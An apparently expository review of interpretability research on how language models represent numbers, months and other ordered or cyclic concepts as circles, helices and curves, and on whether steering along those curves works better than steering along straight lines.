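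### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described number representations using a line as well as circles. They ran GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for periodic patterns in its activations after the first layer. Among the rapidly repeating patterns, those with periods of 2, 5 and 10 were strongest. For numbers below 100, the first principal component also rose roughly linearly. They therefore modeled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions: a itself, and a cosine and sine with each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B showed similar structure.

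With one period, this shape is an ordinary helix, like a spring. With several, it is a line combined with several circles. The period-2 part marks odd and even numbers along a single direction rather than a circle, because sin(πa) is zero for every whole number a and cos(πa) alternates between 1 and −1.

Each period gives different information about a number, as each frequency did in modular addition. The line and the period-100 circle show roughly how large a number is, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle. The period-10 circle separates neighbours by 36 degrees but puts 7 and 17 at the same point. The line alone is enough to put the numbers below 100 in order.

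To test whether this helix fit preserves the information the model uses for addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for one number in an addition with the fitted activation for another. They then measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. In the best layer, the real activation raised it by 8.34 and the helix, which combines circles with a line and uses nine functions, raised it by 7.21. The circles without the line raised it by 6.83, the first nine principal components by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, which rules out the possibility that nine flexible functions would fit any ten or hundred points equally well.

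For addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J combines the helices of the two numbers at the last token into a helix for the sum, much like the Clock algorithm. The helix fit less completely on some other tasks. When the model multiplied by 1.5, the helix raised the score by 5.16 and the principal components raised it by 6.65, so the activations must contain something useful that the helix's nine functions miss.

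The helix and the digit circles are compatible. The period-10 circle is the circle for the last digit. The tens digit can be read from the period-100 circle by subtracting a fixed 16.2 degrees from the angle and choosing the nearest of ten evenly spaced points. After the subtraction, the units digit shifts the angle by at most 16.2 degrees from the correct point, and this method works for shifts of up to 18 degrees. That leaves as little as 1.8 degrees for noise, so the high accuracy of the digit probes suggests that the models also store the tens digit more separately.

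| Concept | Model | Readout | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays and months | GPT-2, Mistral 7B | Clusters of SAE vectors, then principal components | Rings in calendar order | Engels and colleagues |
| Years 1900–1999 | GPT-2 | Order along links between neighbours | Open curve, rank correlation above 0.99 | Modell and colleagues |
| Dates and colour hue | OpenAI text embeddings | Principal components | Loops in calendar and colour-wheel order | Modell and colleagues |
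| Each base-10 digit | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | One circular probe per digit | All digits right for 91% and 92% of numbers | Levy and Geva |
| Whole number up to 2,000 | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | One circular probe | Under 1% right | Levy and Geva |
| Numbers 0–99 | GPT-J | Fit with a line and periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 7.21 of the real activation's 8.34 effect in addition | Kantamneni and Tegmark |

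### Why text produces circles

Networks trained on modular addition need circles for their task, but a model can learn a circle of months without doing any arithmetic. In ordinary text, January appears near February more often than near August. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that this pattern alone is enough to produce the circle.

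Their proof concerns word embeddings, which are vectors learned only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. For words i and j, let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their frequencies and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which they appear together. Earlier work had shown that such embeddings approximately encode the main eigenvectors of the matrix

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is positive for words that appear together more often than chance. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. The embedding's coordinates are the eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

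Now suppose that M depends only on how many months apart two months are, so that Mᵢⱼ = C(j − i), with C(d) = C(−d). Shifting every month by the same amount then changes nothing. Apply the matrix to the list of values cos(30°km), where m is the month and k a whole number. The result for month m is

Σ C(d) cos(30°k(m + d)) = cos(30°km) · Σ C(d) cos(30°kd) − sin(30°km) · Σ C(d) sin(30°kd),

where d runs over the twelve possible shifts. The last sum is zero because the terms for d and −d cancel. The cosine list is therefore an eigenvector, with eigenvalue λₖ = Σ C(d) cos(30°kd). The same argument works for the sine list and gives the same eigenvalue. With equal eigenvalues, the cosine and sine coordinates have the same scale, so together they place the months on a circle.

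The size of each circle is determined by how quickly C falls with distance. For example, if C is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation, then λ₁ ≈ 1.98, λ₂ ≈ 0.98 and λ₃ ≈ 0.61. The first circle is the largest, so it dominates a two-dimensional plot. The second and third, with about 70% and 55% of its radius, bend the loop out of the plane. This explains both the circles that Engels and colleagues saw and the bending that Modell and colleagues pointed out.

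Real text only roughly follows the assumption that the statistics for a pair of months depend only on the distance between them. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) tested it on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. A matrix that depended only on the distance between months explained 87% of the variation in the matrix measured from the text. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart in the plane of the first harmonic (30 predicted) and 66 degrees apart in the plane of the second (60 predicted). The average cosine similarity between the embeddings and their predicted positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the months' names were shuffled.

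Years have a first and a last value, so the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts that they form an open curve. Its coordinates are still sines and cosines, but they do not complete whole numbers of cycles. The predicted curves matched both word embeddings and the activations of a large language model. Language models build their activations from whole contexts, not only from pairs of words, so the proof doesn't cover them and the match there is an empirical finding.

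The month circle also does not depend on months appearing near one another. Karkada and colleagues deleted all 144 month–month entries from a co-occurrence matrix for 25,000 words, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order. Seasonal words across the rest of the vocabulary supply the information, since "ski" appears more often near December and "beach" near August. A handful of these words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

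### When the circle disappears

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reached a similar conclusion with a small autoencoder. Its input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a Wikipedia passage. When the autoencoder compressed this input to 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle, with seasonal words such as "Christmas" near the months they appear with. The presence of "December" in a passage therefore helps the network reconstruct "Christmas".

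As the number of dimensions grew, the months' vectors became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared. Roman numerals kept their order at higher dimensions than the months did. The autoencoder only has to record which words are present, and with enough dimensions it can give a common word its own direction. Word embeddings are trained to fit the co-occurrence pattern itself, so adding dimensions preserves the circle. A language model has to tell months apart and also predict which words appear near them, and neither result shows how these demands balance in a large network.

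Prieto and colleagues distinguish the circles in language models from those in modular addition. In their modular addition data, no pair of numbers occurs together more often than any other, so co-occurrence cannot explain the circle, which the network forms to compute the answer. Keeping only the cosine and sine coordinates of the embeddings left accuracy at 94%, and removing only those coordinates reduced it to 3%.

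A circle of months in a plot could come from word statistics or from a calendar calculation inside the model. GPT-2 has clear weekday and month circles, but Engels and colleagues found that it solved only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 about months. Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right. Its circles are therefore more likely to be traces of word statistics than parts of a working calendar calculation.

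### Other symmetries

Storan and colleagues extended the argument to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, the pattern of which chords appear together changes little when all chords move up or down in pitch, or when a musical inversion swaps major and minor chords. The theory predicts that major and minor chords will form rings in the same plane, and the embeddings matched this prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.98. For stars and other objects in the sky, the symmetry is rotation in three dimensions, and the predicted coordinates are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. Five of the seven language models they examined had activations organised this way.

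The same mathematics would allow a non-orientable shape. Suppose a family of words described unmarked axes in space, and how often two words appeared together depended only on the angle between their axes. The embedding could contain only harmonics that stay the same when an axis is reversed. The simplest of these are built from products of two coordinates, like those that identify an unmarked rod, and they would place the words on a projective plane. The experiments so far don't test this prediction, because months, chords and stars do not have this symmetry.

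### Choosing between candidate shapes

Plotting principal components works only if the concept causes much of the variation in the activations. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, instead asked which of several shapes fits best. Each shape gives a distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) that two labels should have. On a circle of dates, for example, 31 December and 1 January should be close. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) looks for a linear map W that makes the mapped activations match these distances, by minimising

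Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)².

The researchers then measured the mismatch on activations not used for fitting. They compared seven candidates, including lines, circles and separate clusters, on models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

The shape that best fitted the activations for dates depended on the question. Each prompt gave three people and a date for each, such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January". When the prompt ended by asking whose date came first, a circle best fitted the activations at its last token. When it asked which person had a date in a particular season, clusters fitted best. Durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, on which the step from days to weeks is about as long as the step from months to years.

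Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so a question at the end of a prompt cannot change the activations at a date written earlier in the prompt. The circle at the date must therefore remain whatever the question is, but later layers reshape the information as they pass it on. When the question changes, a probe trained at the date could keep working while one trained at the end of the prompt fails.

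SMDS can only compare shapes that someone has listed. The scores were often so close that Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate the best candidates, and they suggest that a model may represent one concept with several shapes at once. Randomly shuffled labels fitted badly, so the method doesn't find a circle in just any data. Adding noise to as few as two of the dimensions it found lowered the models' accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of under 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

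### Learning the shape from the activations

The Manifold Probe of Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, needs labels but no list of shapes. An ordinary linear probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year. Modell's method also learns the target, by choosing a function f of the label z together with the probe's weights to minimise

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)²,

plus penalties that keep both simple. To exclude the trivial answer f = 0, f must have a fixed variance. The method then looks for another function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For a concept on a plain circle, the first two functions would be a cosine and a sine. The learned functions give the curve's coordinates, and a further regression finds the directions in which the model stores them.

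Modell applied the method to the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B. Earlier work had shown that a linear probe can read the date. The new method found other functions of the date that a linear probe can also read, some more accurately than the date itself. Five of them together roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. Steering along the resulting curve changed the release years that the model gave. Neither release date nor the other concept Modell tested, the location of places in the United States, is cyclic. The researcher still has to choose some of the geometry by picking a family of smooth functions on a line, a circle or a map.

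Bhalla and colleagues studied how sparse autoencoders, which need no labels, represent a curved shape. A small, fixed group of dictionary vectors can span the space that contains the shape. Every point is then a different weighted combination of the same vectors, and the group as a whole captures the shape. Alternatively, different vectors can cover different stretches of the shape, with one responding to Monday and another to Tuesday, for example. The paper uses the term "dilution" for the regime between these two, in which many overlapping vectors respond to each point and no compact group accounts for the whole shape.

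In tests on artificial data that included circles, tori and Möbius strips, SAEs captured the shapes best when each input used about four dictionary vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, five types of SAE mostly showed dilution, meaning that they preserved the curves for days, colours and years but spread them over many more vectors than the curves have dimensions. Among the vectors for years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Someone who looked at these vectors one at a time would see narrow detectors and could easily miss the curve.

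This is also a problem for the search that found the calendar circles. If a group captures a shape with few vectors, those vectors can be nearly perpendicular, and vectors that tile distant parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping nine vectors, three each for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity failed to separate the three groups. Measures of which vectors are active together did better. One of these, borrowed from the physics of magnets, estimates a coupling for each pair of vectors, which is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active.

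The test used only nine vectors, but the result suggests that cosine similarity misses some shapes, which may be one reason Engels and colleagues found so few. It does find others, such as the calendar circles. The coupling method recovered known shapes, such as those for temperature and colour, without labels, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless regard such grouping as a workaround, because vectors that respond to several concepts at once make the groups less distinct.

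### A curved line that does not close

Many texts break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a model must track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The count grows from the start of a line to its end, so it has two ends and no cycle.

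When the team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to account for 95% of their variation. Ten dictionary vectors cover this curve, each responding to a range of counts, and for most counts two of them are active. Although the curve is not a line, a linear probe after an early layer explained 98.5% of the variation in the count (R² = 0.985).

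Removing the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, within these dimensions, changed where the model broke the line. Some attention heads estimate how much room is left by rotating the curve for the current count until it lines up with a similar curve for the line width. A rotation can therefore be useful even when the quantity, like this count, is not an angle.

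Gurnee and colleagues explain the twists as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own dimension would use too many dimensions, while placing them all on a single line would make nearby counts hard to tell apart. Ideally, the vectors for neighbouring counts would be similar and those for distant counts perpendicular. Fitting that pattern into a few dimensions makes the curve ripple, so the similarity between two counts falls as they move apart, becomes negative, and then rises again. To detect a cycle, a researcher therefore has to check whether the curve's two ends meet, because ripples in a plot are not evidence of one.

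Models represent other ordered quantities along curves that bend by different amounts. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) examined several of these quantities in three small models. A single principal component captured more than 90% of the variation for column number in a table and for bracket nesting depth, so these curves are nearly straight. For the size of a number, the first component captured only 40–62%, and four or five components were needed. A probe trained on the bracket activations separated the depths well in the training texts but did not work reliably on other texts.

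## Steering experiments: straight lines against paths round the circle

A model might not use a ring that appears in a plot. To find out whether it does, researchers change the position on the ring while the model runs and check whether its answer changes to match.

### Overwriting the day

Engels and colleagues did this with their calendar questions, such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 did no better than guessing on these, but the larger Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. Both larger models had only trivial accuracy on bare modular arithmetic such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so their skill seems tied to the calendar.

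The intervention has five steps.

1. Take the activations at the token for the starting day, at one layer, and keep only their first five principal components. With so few prompts, a probe on thousands of coordinates would overfit.
2. Fit a circular probe for the starting day to these five numbers.
3. Choose a different day and overwrite the activation's point on the circle with that day's exact point. This step needs only the new day's label, not an activation from a prompt about it.
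4. Replace everything else in the activation with its average over all prompts. Otherwise, other traces of the old day could still influence the answer.
5. Let the model finish, and compare the logits (the raw scores before they become probabilities) of the old correct answer and the new one.

Engels and colleagues tried every other starting day on every weekday question, for 294 interventions, and did the same with months, for 1,584. As an upper bound, they replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. In the early layers, overwriting the point on the circle had almost the same effect, especially for weekdays. It also usually worked better than replacing the five principal components, but the comparison is uneven because the five-component version left the rest of the activation unchanged. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to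 the final token.

Steering also worked in a plane found by a sparse autoencoder. In layer 8 of Mistral, a circular probe fitted within that plane moved the logit difference to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the ordinary probe (lower is better). When the researchers applied both probes to layer 6 without refitting them, the ordinary probe lost its effect, with a logit difference of 0.03, while the probe from the autoencoder's plane reached −2.32.

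Engels and colleagues then tested points off the circle in layer 5 of Mistral, using 21 radii from zero to twice the normal radius and 100 angles at each. They concluded from the resulting maps of answers that Mistral encodes the starting day in the angle.

If a model read only the angle, straight-line steering on a flat circle would work fairly well. On the regular heptagon, the line from Monday to Thursday cuts through the inside of the circle, but the angle along it still increases from 0 to 154 degrees, so the nearest day changes from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn. Tuesday and Wednesday are the nearest days for only about 29% of the line, compared with 67% of the arc. At the midpoint, the distance from the centre falls to 0.22 of the circle's radius, where noise can easily change the angle.

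### Two routes between the same days

Wurgaft and colleagues compared straight and curved steering paths in Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 28 and the last token before the model's answer. They fitted a cubic spline (a smooth curve made of cubic pieces) through the centroids in the space of the first 64 principal components. They closed the curve into a loop for weekdays and months, but not for letters and ages.

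They fitted a matching curve to the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the model's probabilities for all the answers, plus one entry for all other tokens combined. They took square roots, which makes ordinary distance a sensible measure of how much two distributions differ. The weekday outputs form a loop too, because the model gives most of its leftover probability to the neighbouring days.

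Linear steering follows the straight line between two centroids. Manifold steering instead interpolates the position u along the fitted curve,

x(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁),

where s turns a position into an activation. For up to 50 pairs of values per task, the researchers placed 50 points along each route, substituted each point into the model on 16 prompts, and averaged the outputs. Both routes end at the same centroid. The comparison is therefore about the points in between, which matter to someone who steers at partial strength but not to someone who only wants to set the day to Thursday.

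Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, which the paper calls teleportation. Near the midpoint of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, the interpretability company Goodfire's own summary of the work, includes a weekday example in which the straight line leads to predictions that are not days of the week.

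Higher harmonics explain the jumps over Tuesday and Wednesday, which a flat circle does not. With three harmonics of equal size, all seven days are equally far apart, and every point on the line from Monday to Thursday is closer to Monday or Thursday than to any of the other five days. Weekday loops in real models bend out of the plane, so they probably fall between this case and the flat circle.

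The orderly sequence along the curve is less surprising, because the spline is built to pass through every intermediate centroid. Substituting the average "Tuesday" activation should produce "Tuesday", so the experiment tests the curve only in the stretches between centroids.

A reverse experiment gives better evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line. The solutions bent towards the activation curve. For weekdays, the fit (R²) was 0.77 to that curve and 0.42 to the straight line; for letters, it was 0.78 and 0.23.

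### Open curves fail too

To measure how unnatural a route is, Wurgaft and colleagues compared the output p at each step with the nearest point q on the output curve, using the distance

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

and added up the distances along the route. They call the total its energy. It is zero if every output lies on the curve. The table also gives the correlations between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve, which describe the shape of the representation and not the success of steering.

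| Concept | Shape | Correlation, curve | Correlation, straight | Energy, curve | Energy, straight | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | Closed | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | Closed | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | Open | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | Open | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

Much of the failure of straight-line steering comes from curvature, which all four concepts share, and not from closure. Straight lines don't do much better on letters and ages, which form open curves, than on weekdays and months, which form loops. Ages have the worst straight-line correlation of the four, and letters fall between months and weekdays. The energy ratios are also nearly the same for closed and open curves, though the energies themselves are hard to compare across tasks because the number of possible answers differs.

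I don't think the correlations rule out an effect of closure. Months did worse than letters despite having half as many values. But they also had the weakest match along the curve, so something else may be wrong with the month fit.

The comparison also has a flaw. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the entire activation on the straight route, but on the curved route they replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. The two procedures should be nearly equivalent for the weekday and letter tasks, which have only 49 and 48 prompts. Since 49 points can vary in at most 48 dimensions, 64 components hold all the differences between the prompts. The ratios of 2.7 and 2.9 for these tasks therefore look like a fair comparison of one closed curve and one open one. The flaw could matter a good deal for the age task, which has 909 prompts.

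In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran the same four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model and confined both routes to 64 components. The difference in energy between the routes almost vanished. On their scale, the energy for weekdays was 0.1014 along the line and 0.1011 along the spline, and for ages it was 0.188 along the line and 0.208 along the spline.

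The weekday tie is weak evidence about the routes because neither steered the model reliably. A weekday was the most likely next token at only 4–5% of the points, and the target day ranked first at the end for only 29% of pairs. Each question appeared in 21 paraphrases, so 64 components probably no longer captured the whole activation, and the part left unchanged may have kept the answer from changing. On ages, however, both routes always reached the target and the spline still had no advantage. Part of the original gap on ages may therefore come from how much of the activation each method replaced.

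### Steering a belief about numbers

A third experiment uses a non-cyclic concept. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's next-number predictions closely matched the distribution, so its activations must contain an estimate of the mean and standard deviation. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth, strongly curved line with two ends.

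The team then steered from a mean of 300 towards 700, aiming to pass through 500 while keeping the spread at 100. Steering along the straight line between the two averages brought the predicted mean to 500 but made the predictions spread far too widely. Steering along a spline through the averages kept the spread much closer to 100.

The same curvature affected probes that read the mean. A set of probes trained together identified which of nine means a list had with 87–99% accuracy, depending on the layer. But a single probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked less and less well on pairs of means further along the curve. Steering along the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 also distorted the spread. Blending the probes for neighbouring means kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

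However, this model also makes wide predictions without steering. When the numbers in the list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. A state off the fitted curve may therefore be one that the model reaches on other prompts, outside the set used to fit the curve.

### What closure adds

A closed loop still creates difficulties that a curve alone does not. One fixed vector can move most values roughly one step forward along a gently curved open line, but around a loop the steps from each value to the next average to zero, however gentle the curve.

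Some non-linear methods look for new coordinates in which the natural path becomes a straight line. An open curve always has such a coordinate, the distance along it, but no flat coordinates preserve distances around a loop. To see why, take four points A, B, C and D, evenly spaced in order around the loop, and count the distance between neighbours as 1. A and C are 2 apart along the loop and B is 1 from each, so in any flat space B must be the midpoint between A and C. By the same argument, D must be at that midpoint too. But B and D are 2 apart along the loop, so they cannot be the same point.

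A loop has two routes between any two values. Goodfire's example goes from Monday to Friday through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, which takes four steps, although going backwards through Sunday and Saturday takes only three. The geometry does not determine which route the user wanted. For opposite values such as January and July, a straight line across a flat circle passes through the centre, which is equally far from all twelve months and does not indicate either route.

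Activations can form a loop even when the concept does not. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small model to predict video frames of a car rocking in a valley. The car's position runs from a wall at one end to a goal at the other, but the two ends had neighbouring activations, which closed the curve. Distances along the output curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the activation curve, but only 0.06 with straight-line distances between activations. When the researchers steered the activations in a straight line, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination, whereas steering along the activation curve made it roll smoothly up the hill.

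The researchers also tested two-dimensional concepts by assigning arbitrary words to places on a grid or a cylinder and giving Llama long random walks between neighbouring places. Llama learned each layout from the prompt. Straight-line steering jumped between distant places on both layouts, even though a cylinder wraps around in one direction and a flat grid doesn't wrap around at all. When the researchers steered along the fitted surface, they could change one coordinate while leaving the other almost unchanged.

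### Other non-linear methods and their baselines

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies principal component analysis to products of two or three coordinates as well as to single coordinates. It moves the activation along the difference between two class averages in the resulting space, then maps it approximately back to the original space. A straight step in the new space becomes a curved one in the original, and its size and direction depend on where the activation started.

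Raval and colleagues compared Curveball with ordinary difference-of-averages steering on four behaviours, such as seeking power, and four traits, such as humour, in two small models. Curveball did better in seven of the eight tests on behaviours. In Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the linear method. On traits, it did better in three tests, tied in one and did worse in four. For rudeness in Llama, it scored 26, compared with 86 for the linear method. In the other model, Phi-3.5-mini, linear steering barely changed any of the four behaviours, so some of Curveball's large advantages there may reflect a weak baseline.

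None of these concepts is cyclic, and the study did not include a spline. Its most relevant result for loops comes from artificial data consisting of two patches on a sphere with adjustable curvature. Linear steering did about as well as Curveball when the surface was nearly flat, but it pushed points far off the surface when the curvature was high. The patches did not close on themselves, so curvature alone was enough to cause the failure.

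Oozeer and colleagues propose Riemannian-manifold steering, which learns how to measure the length of a path. The method trains a small network to turn activations into codes, so that the distance between two codes matches the difference between the model's output distributions. Steering then follows the shortest path by this measure. The method needs a list of the possible answers, but it doesn't need a label for each prompt or advance knowledge of whether the concept forms a loop.

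Oozeer and colleagues compared the learned path with the straight line and the spline on four tasks: weekdays, months, letters and ages. On weekdays, the learned path had about a twelfth of the energy of either alternative and ended on the target day for 76% of pairs. It also had the lowest energy on months, but the highest on letters and ages. They attribute this difference to the number of possible answers. However, the two tasks with few answers are also the two cyclic ones, so these four tasks cannot separate the effect of the number of answers from that of topology.

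Size seems the likelier cause to me. The measure of difference between outputs reaches its maximum once two distributions stop overlapping, so it may be as large for ages 20 and 50 as for 20 and 90. On ages, the learned path passed through only 14% of the values in between, compared with 95% for the spline.

The method also replaced all 4,096 coordinates of the activation, while the other two methods replaced only 64 components. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of its advantage in reaching the target. None of the 22 encoders they trained on 64 components steered the model at all. They have not yet tested a straight line or a spline with all 4,096 coordinates, a comparison that would show how much the path itself contributes.

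The cylindrical hypothesis keeps concepts on straight lines. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to explain why the same steering vector works on some prompts and not on others. For each prompt, they define an axis as the difference between its activation and the activation of a version that expresses the concept. A steering vector has one part along this axis and another perpendicular to it. Because the directions of different concepts overlap, the perpendicular part can help or hinder steering, depending on which way it points around the axis. The cylinder describes these directions, not cyclic concepts.

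Gao and colleagues compare their account with the idealised linear representation hypothesis, in which independent concepts have perpendicular directions, and not with steering along a curve. In tests on 100 concepts, shrinking the perpendicular part made the target concept appear later but kept the text coherent for longer. Prompts with similar axes did not respond similarly to the same vector (correlation −0.03). Steering can evidently be erratic for reasons other than a curved path, so a failed steering vector is weak evidence that a concept is curved and even weaker evidence that it forms a loop.

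### The price of a curve

Linear steering needs two groups of examples and one subtraction. A spline needs a labelled value for every prompt, enough prompts per value to take an average, the order of the values, and a decision about whether the ends meet. The spline also gives no path for activations that lie off it. Curveball needs less prior knowledge but more data; Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per concept. It also has to transform the activation and reverse the transformation for every token the model generates.

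All these methods depend on the choice of layer. Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 so that the model would have finished computing the answer. Only a few layers remain after that, which makes it easier to change the output smoothly, while steering in early layers can move the answer in steps. They list as a limitation that they mostly edited a finished answer rather than a quantity the model was still using to work something out.

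Researchers can label weekdays easily because the seven values and their order are already known, and they can read the model's answer from its next token. Sycophancy and refusal have no agreed list of values to fit a curve through, and their effects appear over whole replies. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether such concepts have a geometry that researchers could recover from the model's behaviour.

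## Tests of whether models use the circle and whether it is continuous

A plot that shows the months in a circle does not establish whether the model works out "six months after August" by moving around that circle, or whether the points between neighbouring months or days represent anything. Two studies from 2026 tested these questions on Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Wurgaft and colleagues steered along loops of weekdays and months. Both found that the circle plays a smaller role than its shape suggests.

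### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama works out which month is eight months after June by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary base-10 arithmetic, and then converting 14 to February. They asked it about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and compared these questions with plain sums such as "6+8=".

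Llama's errors are a first hint that it does not rotate around a circle of months. A model that did should do as well on "four months after November" as on "four months after January". Llama got every answer right when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but its accuracy fell to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and to 31% for larger sums. However, the size of this effect depends on the prompt and the scoring. The closely related Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 questions correctly when Engels and colleagues worded them differently and compared only the scores of the twelve month names.

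Better evidence comes from interventions. Each transformer layer first moves information between tokens and then processes every token with a block of neurons. To find where the model combines the month with the offset, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that looks for a few perpendicular directions carrying one part of the question. If the columns of R are these directions, h₀ is the activation on one prompt and h₁ the activation on another, the method replaces h₀ with

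h = h₀ + R(Rᵀh₁ − Rᵀh₀).

This copies the second prompt's coordinates along the chosen directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts R until the model answers as if only that part of the question had changed. For example, if the directions correctly capture the starting month, copying from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December".

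The team ran the search separately for each task, at the last token in every layer. They used 8 directions in the 4,096-dimensional space for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and sums. The table gives the share of 512 held-out pairs for which the copy at layer 18 had the intended effect.

| Task | Starting value, before the neurons | Offset, before the neurons | Answer, after the neurons |
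|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Plain sums | 62% | 64% | 97% |

On questions about months, the success rate for the starting value dropped by about 80 percentage points just after the layer 18 neurons. So these neurons take in a starting value and an offset and output something that determines the answer, both for calendar questions and for plain sums.

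If the neurons rotated a point around the circle of months, the answer should lie on that circle as soon as it appears. Feucht and colleagues tested this with circular probes. They found the expected circle throughout the network at the token for the starting month or day, but at the last token they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had become available to copy.

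### Exchanging sums and months

To find out what the model represents at layer 18 instead, the team copied activations between tasks. They copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months. If the model represents that result as a number still to be converted to a month, it should answer "February", and it did so about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. The success rate was at least 40% for all three calendar and clock tasks.

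Copying in the opposite direction, from calendar questions into unrelated sums, is more revealing. Copying the result of "six months after August" made the model output 14. Over 60% of such copies produced the predicted sum, if we count answers that were too large by exactly 100. (Calendar sums are small, so the model may never fill in the hundreds place.) The copies never raised the probability of a month name. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers, even though they would be the same point on a circle of months.

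The copies also explain some of Llama's errors. For questions it got wrong, 63% of copies still revealed the correct sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

### Circles of a different period

The model does use circles for this addition, but they have the periods of base-10 numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained circular probes on plain sums, one for each period from 1 to 150. The probes worked best for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the signal for longer periods such as 50 and 100 was strong but more spread out. Without retraining, the same probes showed circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 in the activations for months, weekdays and hours.

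Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the addition of 6 and 8 as several small problems that the model solves in parallel. On the period-2 circle, 0 + 0 gives 0. On the period-5 circle, 1 + 3 gives 4, and on the period-10 circle, 6 + 8 also gives 4. These three circles cannot separate 14 from 4, the number for April, but a period-20 circle puts them on opposite sides, with 4 at 72 degrees and 14 at 252 degrees.

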